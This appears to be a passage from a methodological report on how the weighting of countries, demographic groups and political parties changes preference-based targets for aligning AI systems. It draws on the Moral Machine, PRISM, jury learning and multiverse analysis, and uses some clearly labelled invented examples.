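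For each of these nine dimensions, Awad and colleagues computed an average marginal component effect. This is the probability of sparing characters with an attribute minus the probability of sparing characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varied. Visitors had to spare one side or the other, so an effect of E means that they chose the favoured side in a fraction (1 + E)/2 of cases. The effect for age was 0.49, so they spared the young in 74.5 per cent of cases, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.93 on the Thurstonian scale with equal variances. The weakest effect, for staying on course, was 0.06, which gives a share of 53 per cent and a gap of 0.11.

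The effects depend partly on the mix of questions. The website showed more dilemmas without traffic signals than with them, so the researchers reweighted the answers. They also note that, apart from the random dilemmas, women always faced men and the young always faced the old. Adding dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, and giving them equal weight, would halve the effects for five of the six character contrasts. Comparisons between the dimensions therefore depend on the design as well as on people's values.

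### What was strong and what varied

The strongest preference was for sparing humans rather than pets, followed by sparing more characters and sparing the young. The next strongest were for sparing people who cross legally, people of higher status (executives rather than homeless people), the fit, women and pedestrians. The preference for staying on course was the weakest.

Awad and colleagues then computed the nine effects separately for 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, and grouped the countries by similarity into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, China, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one consists mostly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one.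 Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and for the fit. Western countries had a stronger preference for staying on course.

Only the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for sparing people who cross legally had about the same average strength in all three clusters. But the country effects for sparing pedestrians run from about zero to about 0.2, so a designer who compared only the cluster averages would miss most of the variation between countries.

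### Reweighting the American volunteers

The volunteers were not representative of any country's population. About 70 per cent of those who gave their details were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues compared the American volunteers with the American Community Survey, the source of the simulated US assembly's profiles, and found that men and young people were overrepresented.

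The researchers then poststratified the American answers. They used six age groups, two sexes, five income levels and five education levels, which make 300 cells. They dropped the 20 cells that had no volunteers, which held less than 4 per cent of the census sample, and weighted the other 280 to their census shares.

The five strongest preferences kept their order and changed little in size. The one clear exception among the nine was the preference for sparing pedestrians, the second-weakest worldwide. *The Moral Machine experiment* states that all the other preferences kept their direction and order, but it doesn't specify whether the pedestrian preference reversed or only changed rank.

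The small changes make sense because the groups differed little. In a regression that included age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, being a man rather than a woman changed the chance of the preferred choice by less than 10 percentage points on every dimension. Raising women from 28 to 50 per cent of the sample moves 22 points of weight, so it should change the share making the preferred choice by less than about 2.2 points.

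This check covers only one country and four attributes, and leaves out politics, religion and race. Like any weighting, it also assumes that the volunteers think like the other people in their cells, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption.

### Applying the unanimity test

Because the website assigned dilemmas at random, the effect in a whole population is the weighted average of the effects in its groups, so the unanimity test works as it does for votes. An effect passes if it has the same sign in every group.

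Awad and colleagues split the respondents in six ways, comparing older with younger people, men with women, less with more educated people, richer with poorer, conservatives with progressives, and the very religious with the non-religious. All nine effects were positive in all 12 groups. For example, both progressives and conservatives preferred to spare the person of higher status, and both men and women preferred to spare women.

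Countries are a harder test. The ranges below are approximate because they come from the axes of the supplement's country plots:

| Preference, strongest first | Country effects | Equivalent share | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65 to 85% | Same direction, size varies |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80% | Same direction, fairly similar size |
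| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80% | Same direction, size varies by cluster |
| Legal crossing over illegal | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63 to 73% | Same direction, similar size in all clusters |
| Higher status over lower | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60 to 75% | Same direction, size varies |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53 to 63% | Same direction, size varies |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50 to 65% | Absent or reversed in a few countries |
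| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50 to 60% | Close to zero in some countries |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50 to 55% | Close to zero in some countries |

Six of the nine preferences pass, but the utility gap for sparing the young could range from about 0.74 to 1.19, depending on the country weights.

It isn't clear that the three weakest preferences survive a change of weights. Awad and colleagues report a preference for sparing women in "nearly all countries", which implies at least one exception. Some exceptions may be due to chance, because the smallest country sample had only 101 people. If each completed one session, they made about 200 choices between women and men. With a sample that small, a true effect of 0.10 would be measured as zero or negative about 8 per cent of the time. A designer checking whether a preference is really reversed somewhere should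 start with the countries with larger samples.

The demographic comparison used one attribute at a time, so a combination such as young, non-religious men could still go the other way.

This test also differs from a target utility in that each effect is an average over many dilemmas, whereas a target is fitted to particular pairs. A country's respondents can favour the young on average and still spare an old woman who is crossing legally over a boy who isn't. So a change of weights may reverse the result for that pair even if no weights would reverse the average preference for the young.

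### A second check in 42 countries

The same website offered three classic versions of the trolley problem. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, at least 200 from each country. In the Switch version, a man can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, the man has to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

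On average across countries, 81 per cent of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, so it passes the unanimity test.

The majority for pushing someone off the bridge is much less secure. Acceptance of Footbridge averaged 51 per cent but varied widely between countries, so it was almost certainly below half in some of them. That average counts every country equally. Weighting countries by population could easily turn the majority into a minority, because China was among the Eastern countries least willing to accept a sacrifice.

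Age weights might do the same. About 75 per cent of those who gave their details were under 32, and research cited in the study found that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen over recent decades. A sample with a representative share of older people would probably have been less willing to push.

The weights don't change the ranking of the three sacrifices, but they may change the point at which a sacrifice becomes unacceptable.

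### Counting countries or counting people

The global effects in the Moral Machine weight each country by the number of decisions its visitors made, and the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. The supplement describes two alternatives, weighting countries equally or weighting them by population.

Here is the difference for one dimension, sparing the young. The four countries are invented, but their effects follow the reported order, with the Eastern country lowest and the Southern one highest.

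| Country | Effect | Volunteers | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Eastern | 0.40 | 20,000 | 1,400 million |
| Large Western | 0.50 | 448,000 | 340 million |
| Southern | 0.60 | 50,000 | 130 million |
| Small Western | 0.50 | 2,000 | 0.7 million |

| Weights | Average effect | Share for the young | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By volunteers | 0.51 | 75.3% | 0.97 |
| Equal for each country | 0.50 | 75.0% | 0.95 |
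| By population | 0.43 | 71.6% | 0.81 |

Switching from equal weights to population weights moves half of the total weight between countries, but the share falls by only 3.4 points because the countries broadly agree. An exchange rate based on this gap would fall by about 44 per cent if the utility curve had a slope of 0.25.

The real shift would probably have the same sign. China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan all belong to the Eastern cluster, where the preference for the young is weakest, and they account for a far larger share of the world's people than of its countries.

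A weaker preference could reverse. Suppose the effects for sparing women were 0.10 in the large Western country, 0.25 in the Southern one and 0.12 in the small Western one. The population-weighted average would turn negative if the effect in the large Eastern country were below about −0.05. With equal weights, the average would turn negative only if that country's effect were below −0.47.

### Whose preferences should count

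Awad and colleagues write that each of their three ways of weighting countries is "both justifiable and open to criticism". The disagreement is about who is entitled to a say, so more data would not settle it.

The preferences that count could be those of a country's nationals, who elect the government that regulates its roads, or those of all its residents. Counting residents has the advantage of including foreigners who live there and face the same cars, and it fits a rule that applies to everyone in a territory. The Moral Machine data can't separate the two groups because the experiment located people by their internet address, so a tourist in Paris counted toward France.

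The supplement argues for considering users' preferences because its volunteers resemble the technically minded people who are likely to buy self-driving cars first, and a car that offends its buyers will not sell. But these cars also put other people at risk. The supplement notes that wealthier people may be overrepresented among volunteers in unequal countries, where the preference for sparing people of higher status is stronger. Cars built to suit their owners could therefore protect the rich at the expense of everyone else. Similarly, a target utility fitted to the preferences of a language model's users would leave out other people affected by what those users do with it.

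The remaining option is to count everyone in the world, which suits a model that people use everywhere. If each person counts equally, a few large countries dominate. Giving every country the same total weight prevents that, but it gives each resident of Luxembourg more than 2,000 times the weight of each resident of India.

I expect most designers to settle this by default, using whatever average is already published. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models by their distance from the aggregate human effects, so it keeps the volunteer sample's weights. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) builds a separate panel for each country, which avoids weighting countries against each other but still requires weighting people within each country. Each panel has one persona for each of three age groups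 and one for the country as a whole, and its starting consensus counts all four equally, regardless of the population's age distribution.

A designer doesn't have to adopt a preference, even a unanimous one. The German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, although Awad and colleagues found a preference for sparing the young in every country they analysed. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects more generally to treating survey answers as values, since people may answer from prejudice rather than a belief in equality or justice.

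### The same people with a third option

Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine found preferences for unequal treatment because it gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. They asked more than 2,300 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each dimension. Half had to choose between two groups, such as men and women. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

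When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent preferred to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it. If a designer fits a utility gap to each result, counting every answer for equal treatment as half a vote for each side, the gap is 1.64 in the first case and at most 0.04 in the second. Reweighting the forced answers could not reveal the preference for equal treatment, because people had no way to record it.

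In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues point out that the first two options mentioned killing while the third mentioned only treating lives equally, which made it sound more attractive. Bigman and Gray had also tested a less flattering version of the third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6 per cent for sex and 84.7 per cent for status, but 53.1 per cent of respondents now preferred to save people who obey the law.

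The reply also reports another measure from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, 585,531 users set a slider for each dimension, and could put it in the middle to show that the attribute shouldn't matter. The preferences for humans, more lives, the young and legal crossing were still strong. The most common answer was the middle for sex, fitness, pedestrians, staying on course and status, although status had been a fairly strong preference in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas exposed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

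The sliders were not neutral, though, because each one started at an estimate based on the user's own choices in the dilemmas. This may have kept some answers close to the original results. The two groups' results still differ on age, where the sliders show a strong preference for the young but about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment.

Of the eight preferences Bigman and Gray tested, only sparing more lives came out ahead in all of these formats. The preference for higher status is the clearest example of one that survives any change of weights but still depends on the question. It was positive in all 12 demographic groups and all 130 countries, yet most people rejected it when the question gave them that option.

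The format of a question can also affect the size of a preference more than weighting does. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, where the characters also differed in other ways, the share of people who chose to spare women ranged from about 50 to 65 per cent across countries. When Bigman and Gray asked respondents directly and forced them to choose, 87.7 per cent chose women.

### What this suggests for a model's target

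If a target utility behaved like the Moral Machine's effects, its strongest preferences would mostly keep their direction under any reasonable weights, but its weak ones could reverse. A designer with limited time should therefore test the weak preferences under several weighting schemes and the strong ones with different wordings, including one that allows indifference.

This remains an inference, because no study appears to have fitted a target utility to these choices under different country weights and trained a model on the results. The dilemmas also cover a much narrower range than the outcomes in the simulated US assembly. For example, they never mention the victims' nationality, so they provide no evidence about exchange rates between American and Japanese lives.

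Changing the weights may also reverse a preference in a simulated panel when it would not in a human one. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave 10,000 of these dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, now fairly old models, with 14 personas. GPT-4o favoured people of higher status when it answered as a conservative and people of lower status when it answered as a progressive. Real conservatives and progressives lean the same way as each other, so no mix of them would reverse the preference. If the two personas had effects of 0.4 and −0.2, say, the simulated panel would favour people of lower status once progressives made up more than two thirds of it.

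A panel of simulated nationals may seem robust to country weights only because the model ignores nationality. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested four models on similar dilemmas set in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, each in the local language. The models' differences between countries had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the human differences. In 48 per cent of the results on saving more people or fewer, a model behaved identically for all four countries.

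A designer could first test the human side without a language model. Awad and colleagues have published the individual decisions, so the designer could fit utilities to them three times, weighting countries by number of volunteers, equally, and by population, and then count how many pairs of outcomes change order.

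## Panels of real people: PRISM and jury learning

Awad and colleagues collected moral preferences but did not use them to choose or train an AI system. Two other research teams changed who sat on a panel of real people and measured the effect on a chatbot or a content filter. Both teams used models that are now long out of date, but later researchers have repeated parts of each test.

### Panels that choose a chatbot

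*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models from late 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each participant typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from 1 to 100.

The researchers wanted to know how a panel's choice affects people who are not on it. Ideally, they write, they would have trained a model on each panel's feedback. Instead, they let each panel choose one of the 21 existing models:

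1. Draw a panel at random from the US participants. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative sample. Others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.
2. Give the panel the model with the highest average rating among its members.
3. Calculate how satisfied other people would be with that model. The researchers did this for the whole US sample, and for people who were not men, not white or under 45.
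4. Repeat with new random panels to see how much the result varies.

They measured satisfaction with a model by its average rating and by how often people preferred its reply when it was among those shown.

Smaller representative panels picked a poor model by chance more often than larger ones. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole US sample less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Groups left out of a panel generally got models they liked less.

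The all-white panels were an exception on one measure. They appeared to serve the population as a whole better than representative panels of the same size, but non-white people were worse off.

The results were similar in the UK sample, and when the researchers estimated participants' ratings of models they had never seen. But the US sample had only 230 people after the researchers rebalanced it to match the census, so its subgroups were small. Participants also chose their own topics, so the experiment can't show whether a group preferred a model because the group has different tastes or because it talked about subjects the model handles well.

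No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model won only 45 per cent of the choices in which it appeared, usually against three rivals. If those rivals were equally popular and people chose in proportion to popularity, it would beat any one of them about 71 per cent of the time. A target utility fitted to pairwise choices could therefore put the model well ahead, although more than half the participants had preferred something else.

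### How the average can rise while one group loses

Kirk and colleagues don't explain why the all-white panels did better on average, but chance probably played a part. A large enough representative panel would choose the model with the highest average rating in the population, so an all-white panel can do better on average only when the representative panel is small enough to make mistakes.

In this invented example, 70 per cent of a population is white. On average, white people rate model X 70 and model Y 66, while non-white people rate X 60 and Y 66. The population average is then 67 for X and 66 for Y. Within each group, the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points.

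| Panel | Chance of choosing X | Average rating, everyone | White people | Non-white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 white people | 95% | 66.9 | 69.8 | 60.3 |
| 100 representative people | 65% | 66.7 | 68.6 | 62.1 |
| 10,000 representative people | Nearly 100% | 67.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 |

The all-white panel sees a 4-point lead for X, so it rarely chooses Y. The representative panel of the same size sees a lead of only 1 point and wrongly chooses Y about a third of the time. Those mistakes lower the population average slightly, but they benefit non-white people.

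The last row is the most relevant to a simulated panel, which can easily have 10,000 members. It represents the population accurately and gives non-white people the worst result in the table. Population weights make a group count in proportion to its size, but the group can still be outvoted. In this example, Y would win only if non-white people had more than 40 per cent of the weight.

Across the three panels, the population average differs by 0.3 points and the average for non-white people differs by 2.1 points. A designer who compared only the population averages might conclude that the choice of panel hardly matters.

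### Later tests with newer models

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues came closer to the experiment Kirk and colleagues had wanted to run. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. They then trained separate copies of seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group.

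Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings, and copies trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than copies trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's rather than men's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.5 points. The researchers found no significant effect on the quality a copy was not trained for. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not detectably change emotional awareness.

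These results show that the make-up of a panel can change a trained model's behaviour, but they don't show which groups were better off. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the replies, so a lower score doesn't mean that conservatives or Black participants would have liked the reply less.

The way the researchers combined the ratings also affected toxicity. Training on every rating reduced it by 24.2 points compared with an untrained copy, while training on the majority's rating reduced it by only 15.8. Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, but that explains little of the difference, because training on the average rating for each reply reduced toxicity by 22.9 points. This supports training on the panel share, as Mazeika and colleagues did, rather than on the winner of each vote.

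Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, changed the party mix directly. They generated feedback from real survey answers, then trained one copy of a model on feedback from a mix of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and another copy on the reverse. Depending on the model, the two copies gave different answers to between 12 and 41 per cent of 160 new questions on which the parties disagree. In all 15 runs, the average difference was in the expected political direction. For one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the copies still differed on about 40 per cent of questions when the researchers had removed the questions' whole subject area from training. Party weights can therefore affect a model's answers on subjects that the panel never voted on.

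In a smaller experiment, they gradually replaced each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population. The total variation distance between the two copies' party mixes follows from the proportions:

| Feedback from the general population | Distance between the party mixes | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 16.9% |
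| 75% | 0.20 | 10.0% |
| All | 0.00 | 3.8% |

This comes closest to measuring how far changing the weights moves a trained model, but it comes from one run of a very small model on deliberately partisan questions. The 3.8 per cent in the last row presumably reflects random variation in the feedback and training. The Pew and Gallup party shares that Clinton used differed by only 0.06, so the difference between models trained on them might be hard to distinguish from random variation.

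How much demographic reweighting changes a model also depends on the strength of the training. In a version of the main experiment with lighter training, copies trained on opposite mixes differed on only 3 to 4 per cent of questions. A small change may mean that the groups agree, or that the training was too weak to reveal their disagreement.

Like PRISM, two other studies kept the models fixed and compared how groups rank them. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group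 and tenth in the older one. Age may matter more than party when people judge chatbots, though this may not be true of votes on public policy.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped votes from LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn language groups disagreed about the winner 42 to 47 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single choice on the pooled votes, but it did poorly with some groups.

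They propose choosing among several models at random, with probabilities that give the best guaranteed result across a range of group weights. The designer sets the range as a maximum total variation distance from the starting weights. When any weights were allowed on LMArena, the method spread its choice over four models. This raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it slightly in the best-served ones.

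A developer who trains one model on one target can't spread the choice in this way, but can still consider the worst-off group. In the invented example, choosing Y would lower the population average by 1 point and raise the lowest group average from 60 to 66.

In all these tests, people can choose only from the options they are given. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the replies in PRISM are so alike that some differences in values are hard to learn from them with standard training methods. Groups may therefore disagree more than their choices between chatbots suggest.

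### Juries with adjustable seats

In PRISM, the panel's composition affected which finished model people received. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that classifies online comments as toxic or not and lets the user change the panel's composition after training.

The training data contained 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters reported their gender, race, politics and other attributes. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people rating the same comment disagreed 35.9 per cent of the time. The usual approach combines each comment's ratings into one label and trains a classifier on the labels, which fixes each group's influence before anyone uses the classifier.

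Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each person would rate a new comment. It combines the text with what it has learned about that person and about the groups they belong to, much as a film service predicts a subscriber's ratings. The user then assigns 12 seats, for example six to women and six to men, and the system does the following:

1. Draw 12 people from the dataset who fit the seats.
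2. Predict each person's rating of the comment and take the average.
3. Repeat with 100 juries of the same make-up.
4. Take the median of the 100 averages, and call the comment toxic if it is at least 1.

The median limits the influence of a few unusual jurors or bad predictions. The spread of the 100 results indicates how much the decision depends on which members of each group happen to serve.

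Modeling individuals made the system more accurate. A standard classifier's predictions of each person's rating were off by an average of 0.90 points. A version of the system given only people's demographic groups was off by 0.81, and the full version by 0.61. Less than a third of the improvement came from demographic groups, and the rest came from differences between people in the same group, which demographic weights can't adjust for.

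The standard classifier's average error also hid a large difference between groups. Its error was 0.83 points for Asian participants and 1.12 for Black participants, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 under jury learning.

### What the moderators' juries changed

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed the choices of 16 moderators. Under the standard approach, the people rating a comment were on average 74 per cent white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, about nine in every twelve, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members.

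Most moderators had goals other than matching a population. Thirteen said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments had targeted. Giving priority to targeted groups gives more weight to the people the decision affects most, rather than weighting people by population share.

On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversed decisions mostly concerned contentious comments, on which pairs of people disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent on the rest.

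Some of these reversals may have come from the prediction method, which the researchers changed at the same time as the jury composition. When both systems predicted the average rating of the same ten people, the standard classifier was wrong by 0.41 points and jury learning by 0.27, so the two would have disagreed on some comments even with identical juries. To isolate the effect of composition, the researchers would have had to run jury learning with the dataset's original mix as well.

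About 86 per cent of decisions stayed the same, although the moderators had moved roughly half of the total weight between racial groups. As in the Moral Machine, a large change in weights left most results the same, and the closest ones were the most likely to change.

The system can also find the smallest change in jury seats that would reverse a decision. With two groups, that means rounding the weight needed for a reversal up to a whole number of jurors, so a group that needs 40 per cent of the weight needs five of the twelve seats.

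### Predicting people before weighting them

As with a simulated panel's stored votes, a designer can reweight jury learning's predictions without repeating the computationally intensive step, in this case learning to predict each person's votes. Stored votes cover only the questions the panel answered. A model of each person can also estimate votes on new questions, but its errors then affect the result.

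Petrova and colleagues use a related method to rank chatbots. They estimate a general score for each model and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, then add the adjustments according to census weights. Anyone with the estimates can apply different weights without collecting more votes. But the method averages scores rather than votes, which gives strong preferences extra influence. Because it only adds the group adjustments, it also can't represent an opinion found only among, say, older Democrats.

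In contrast, *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) describes a method that rebalances the raters to match a chosen population before training. This is simpler, but switching to a different population requires retraining.

Newer systems have improved on jury learning's predictions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a model that matches or beats jury learning on every dataset tested and trains about twice as fast. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) accounts for both the rater's group and the group that a comment targets, so a user can prioritize the people at risk of harm.

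Gordon and colleagues had already let the jury's makeup depend on the comment, for example by seating more women for comments about women. This works for a filter that judges each comment separately, but it can produce inconsistent preferences when the goal is to fit a target utility. Suppose one group ranks x above y above z, and another ranks them in reverse. If the first group has most of the weight when the panel compares x with y and y with z, but the second has most when it compares x with z, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, which no single set of scores can reproduce.

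Adjustable seats also need enough real people to fill them. The jury system doesn't let users select a group with too few members in the dataset, and Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4 per cent of the moderators' seat descriptions because the dataset had too few people with the specified combination of attributes. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gives a reason for caution about having a language model answer for the missing people. When researchers told language models to judge politeness as members of 11 demographic groups, the ratings moved in the direction of the group's real difference from the average for only five groups.

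## How to report the dependence on weights

Jury learning lets a user change the makeup of the jury and see which decisions change. Similarly, a team that fits a target utility can fit it under every weighting scheme it could reasonably have used and publish all the results. Psychologists already report some of their analyses this way, and they have learned how such reports can mislead.

### Running every reasonable analysis

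*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes repeating the same test for every reasonable combination of data-processing choices, such as whom to exclude and where to split a scale into groups. Readers can then see how fragile a result is and which choices it depends on.

Steegen et al. tried this on a study of 275 women, which had reported that single women were less religious at the fertile point of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). They collected alternative analysis choices, mainly from the original team's other papers: five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to decide who counts as single and several rules for excluding participants. These made 180 combinations, of which 60 were self-contradictory. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a p-value below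 0.05, about as many as chance would produce if there were no effect.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, describe a similar method. Researchers list all the analyses that are justified, valid and not redundant, plot the results together, and test them jointly. The plot usually sorts the results from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that marks the options used for each, so readers can easily see if all the low results share one option. The paper applies the method to three published findings about distinctively Black names and the names of hurricanes. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

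A team with a simulated panel can list its weighting schemes and plot the results in the same way. The joint test doesn't apply here, because it is designed to detect whether an effect exists, and the team wants to know how far apart the targets are.

### A procedure for a simulated panel

1. Write down what the target is for, which population it should represent and which years it should cover. List the weighting schemes that suit this purpose, give a reason for each, and name the one that will be used for training. Do all this before anyone sees the votes.
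2. Collect the votes and store each one with the persona's full profile, the prompt and the name of the answering model.
3. Calculate the panel shares under every scheme from the same votes.
4. Refit the utilities under every scheme, with the same questions and settings.
5. Resample the personas within each group about 1,000 times, and apply every scheme to each resample.
6. Report the range of each outcome's utility and rank, the reversal weight for each contested pair, and the correlation between the targets.

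The first step follows advice from Cummins, whose simulations gave very different results under different settings. Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance on the intended use, the human benchmark and the measure of success, and preregister the settings they will try. A team that lists its settings after seeing the votes can leave out an inconvenient weighting scheme without noticing.

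Cummins also recommends choosing settings on one half of the human data and checking them on the other. In a test with 85 participants, the best settings gave a correlation of 0.169 between two psychological scales, almost the same as the human correlation of 0.165 in the first half. For the other half, the same settings gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. With 500 respondents and a different measure, the match with human data fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A team can use this check to choose an answering model or a prompt, but not to decide whose views should count, because no human data contain the right answer to that question.

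### A filled-in example

In this invented example, the target should represent the adult public. The panel has 200 personas who support party A, 200 who support party B and 200 who support neither, and all of them vote on every pair of five outcomes. The team lists three schemes, with party shares borrowed from Clinton's poll:

| Scheme | Party A | Party B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No party weights | 40% | 31% | 29% |
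| Pew shares | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| Gallup shares | 28% | 31% | 41% |

The fitted utilities are as follows. Each outcome's utility is the average of its utility gaps, a simple least-squares fit.

| Outcome | No party weights | Pew shares | Gallup shares | Range | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rivers | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Railway | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 2 or 3 |
| Tax cut | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 2 or 3 |
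| Longer school year | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.30 | 0.06 | 4 |
| Stadium | −0.90 | −0.88 | −0.87 | 0.03 | 5 |

Six of the ten pairs have the same majority in all three groups, so no weights can reverse those votes. The next table lists the other four, with shares for the outcome named first. The team found each reversal weight by varying one group's weight while keeping the weights of the other two in the ratio of their Pew shares.

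| Contested pair | A | B | Neither | Panel share across schemes | Reversal weight | Group's weight across schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway or tax cut | 90% | 14% | 46% | 48.4 to 53.7% | 33% for A | 28 to 40% |
| Tax cut or longer school year | 18% | 90% | 62% | 53.3 to 58.5% | 45% for A | 28 to 40% |
| Clean rivers or tax cut | 95% | 46% | 79% | 73.1 to 74.9% | 90% for B | 31 to 32% |
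| Longer school year or stadium | 86% | 46% | 66% | 65.3 to 67.8% | 87% for B | 31 to 32% |

Only the choice between the railway and the tax cut depends on the weighting scheme. The tax cut's win over the longer school year is less secure than the other two, because it would reverse if party A's share were just five points above its largest.

Resampling shows how much of this could be chance. Each panel share has a standard error of 1.5 to 1.9 points. Switching from no party weights to the Gallup shares lowers the railway's share by 5.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is only 0.5 points because both schemes use the same votes. The weights clearly affect this vote. It is less clear that the Gallup shares give the tax cut a majority, because about one resample in six would still put the railway ahead. With 2,000 distinct personas in each group, the railway would almost never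 come out ahead.

### Why a high correlation can hide a reversed pair

The targets with no party weights and the targets with the Gallup shares correlate at 0.99, even though the railway and the tax cut swap ranks. An outcome counts for more in a correlation the further its utility lies from the average. The rivers and the stadium account for 96 per cent of the sum behind this correlation, and the railway and the tax cut together for less than 0.1 per cent. The correlation therefore mostly shows that both sets of targets rate clean rivers high and the stadium low.

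A rank correlation has the same weakness in a long list. For n outcomes, it equals

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places each outcome moves. The simulated US assembly had 373 outcomes. If one of them fell from first place to fiftieth and the 49 below it each moved up one, the rank correlation would still be 0.9997. If every outcome except the last swapped places with a neighbour, it would be 0.99996.

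A report should count the reversed pairs and name the important ones. A reversal between lives in two countries matters a great deal, but few people will care if two kinds of park swap ranks.

### When the list of schemes is poor

Anyone can make a target look fragile by adding unreasonable weighting schemes, or make it look solid by adding near-copies of one scheme. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this problem in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* They describe a large multiverse analysis in political science whose results varied enormously. A critic then fixed the research question and found that many of the analyses no longer made sense, and that those analyses had caused much of the variation.

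A panel's designer might weight the parties equally for neutrality or use survey shares to represent the public. A single range of target values covering both schemes would mix uncertainty about the facts with disagreement about the aim, so the designer should report the results for each aim in a separate table.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when options are arbitrary and when one is better justified. A team can use the same question to shorten its list of weighting schemes. If the team has reliable counts for every cell and enough personas in each, poststratification is better justified than raking, so it can drop raking. If two respected polls disagree about party shares, it should keep a scheme based on each poll.

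Weighting schemes that are nearly the same are harder to spot. A team could weight its panel to twelve monthly versions of the Korean resident register and find that the target hardly moves. This wouldn't show whether the target depends on party weights, because none of the twelve schemes changes them. A simple safeguard is to publish the total variation distance between each scheme and the one used for training. In the example, the scheme without party weights is 0.07 from the Pew shares, and the Gallup shares are 0.06 from the Pew shares.

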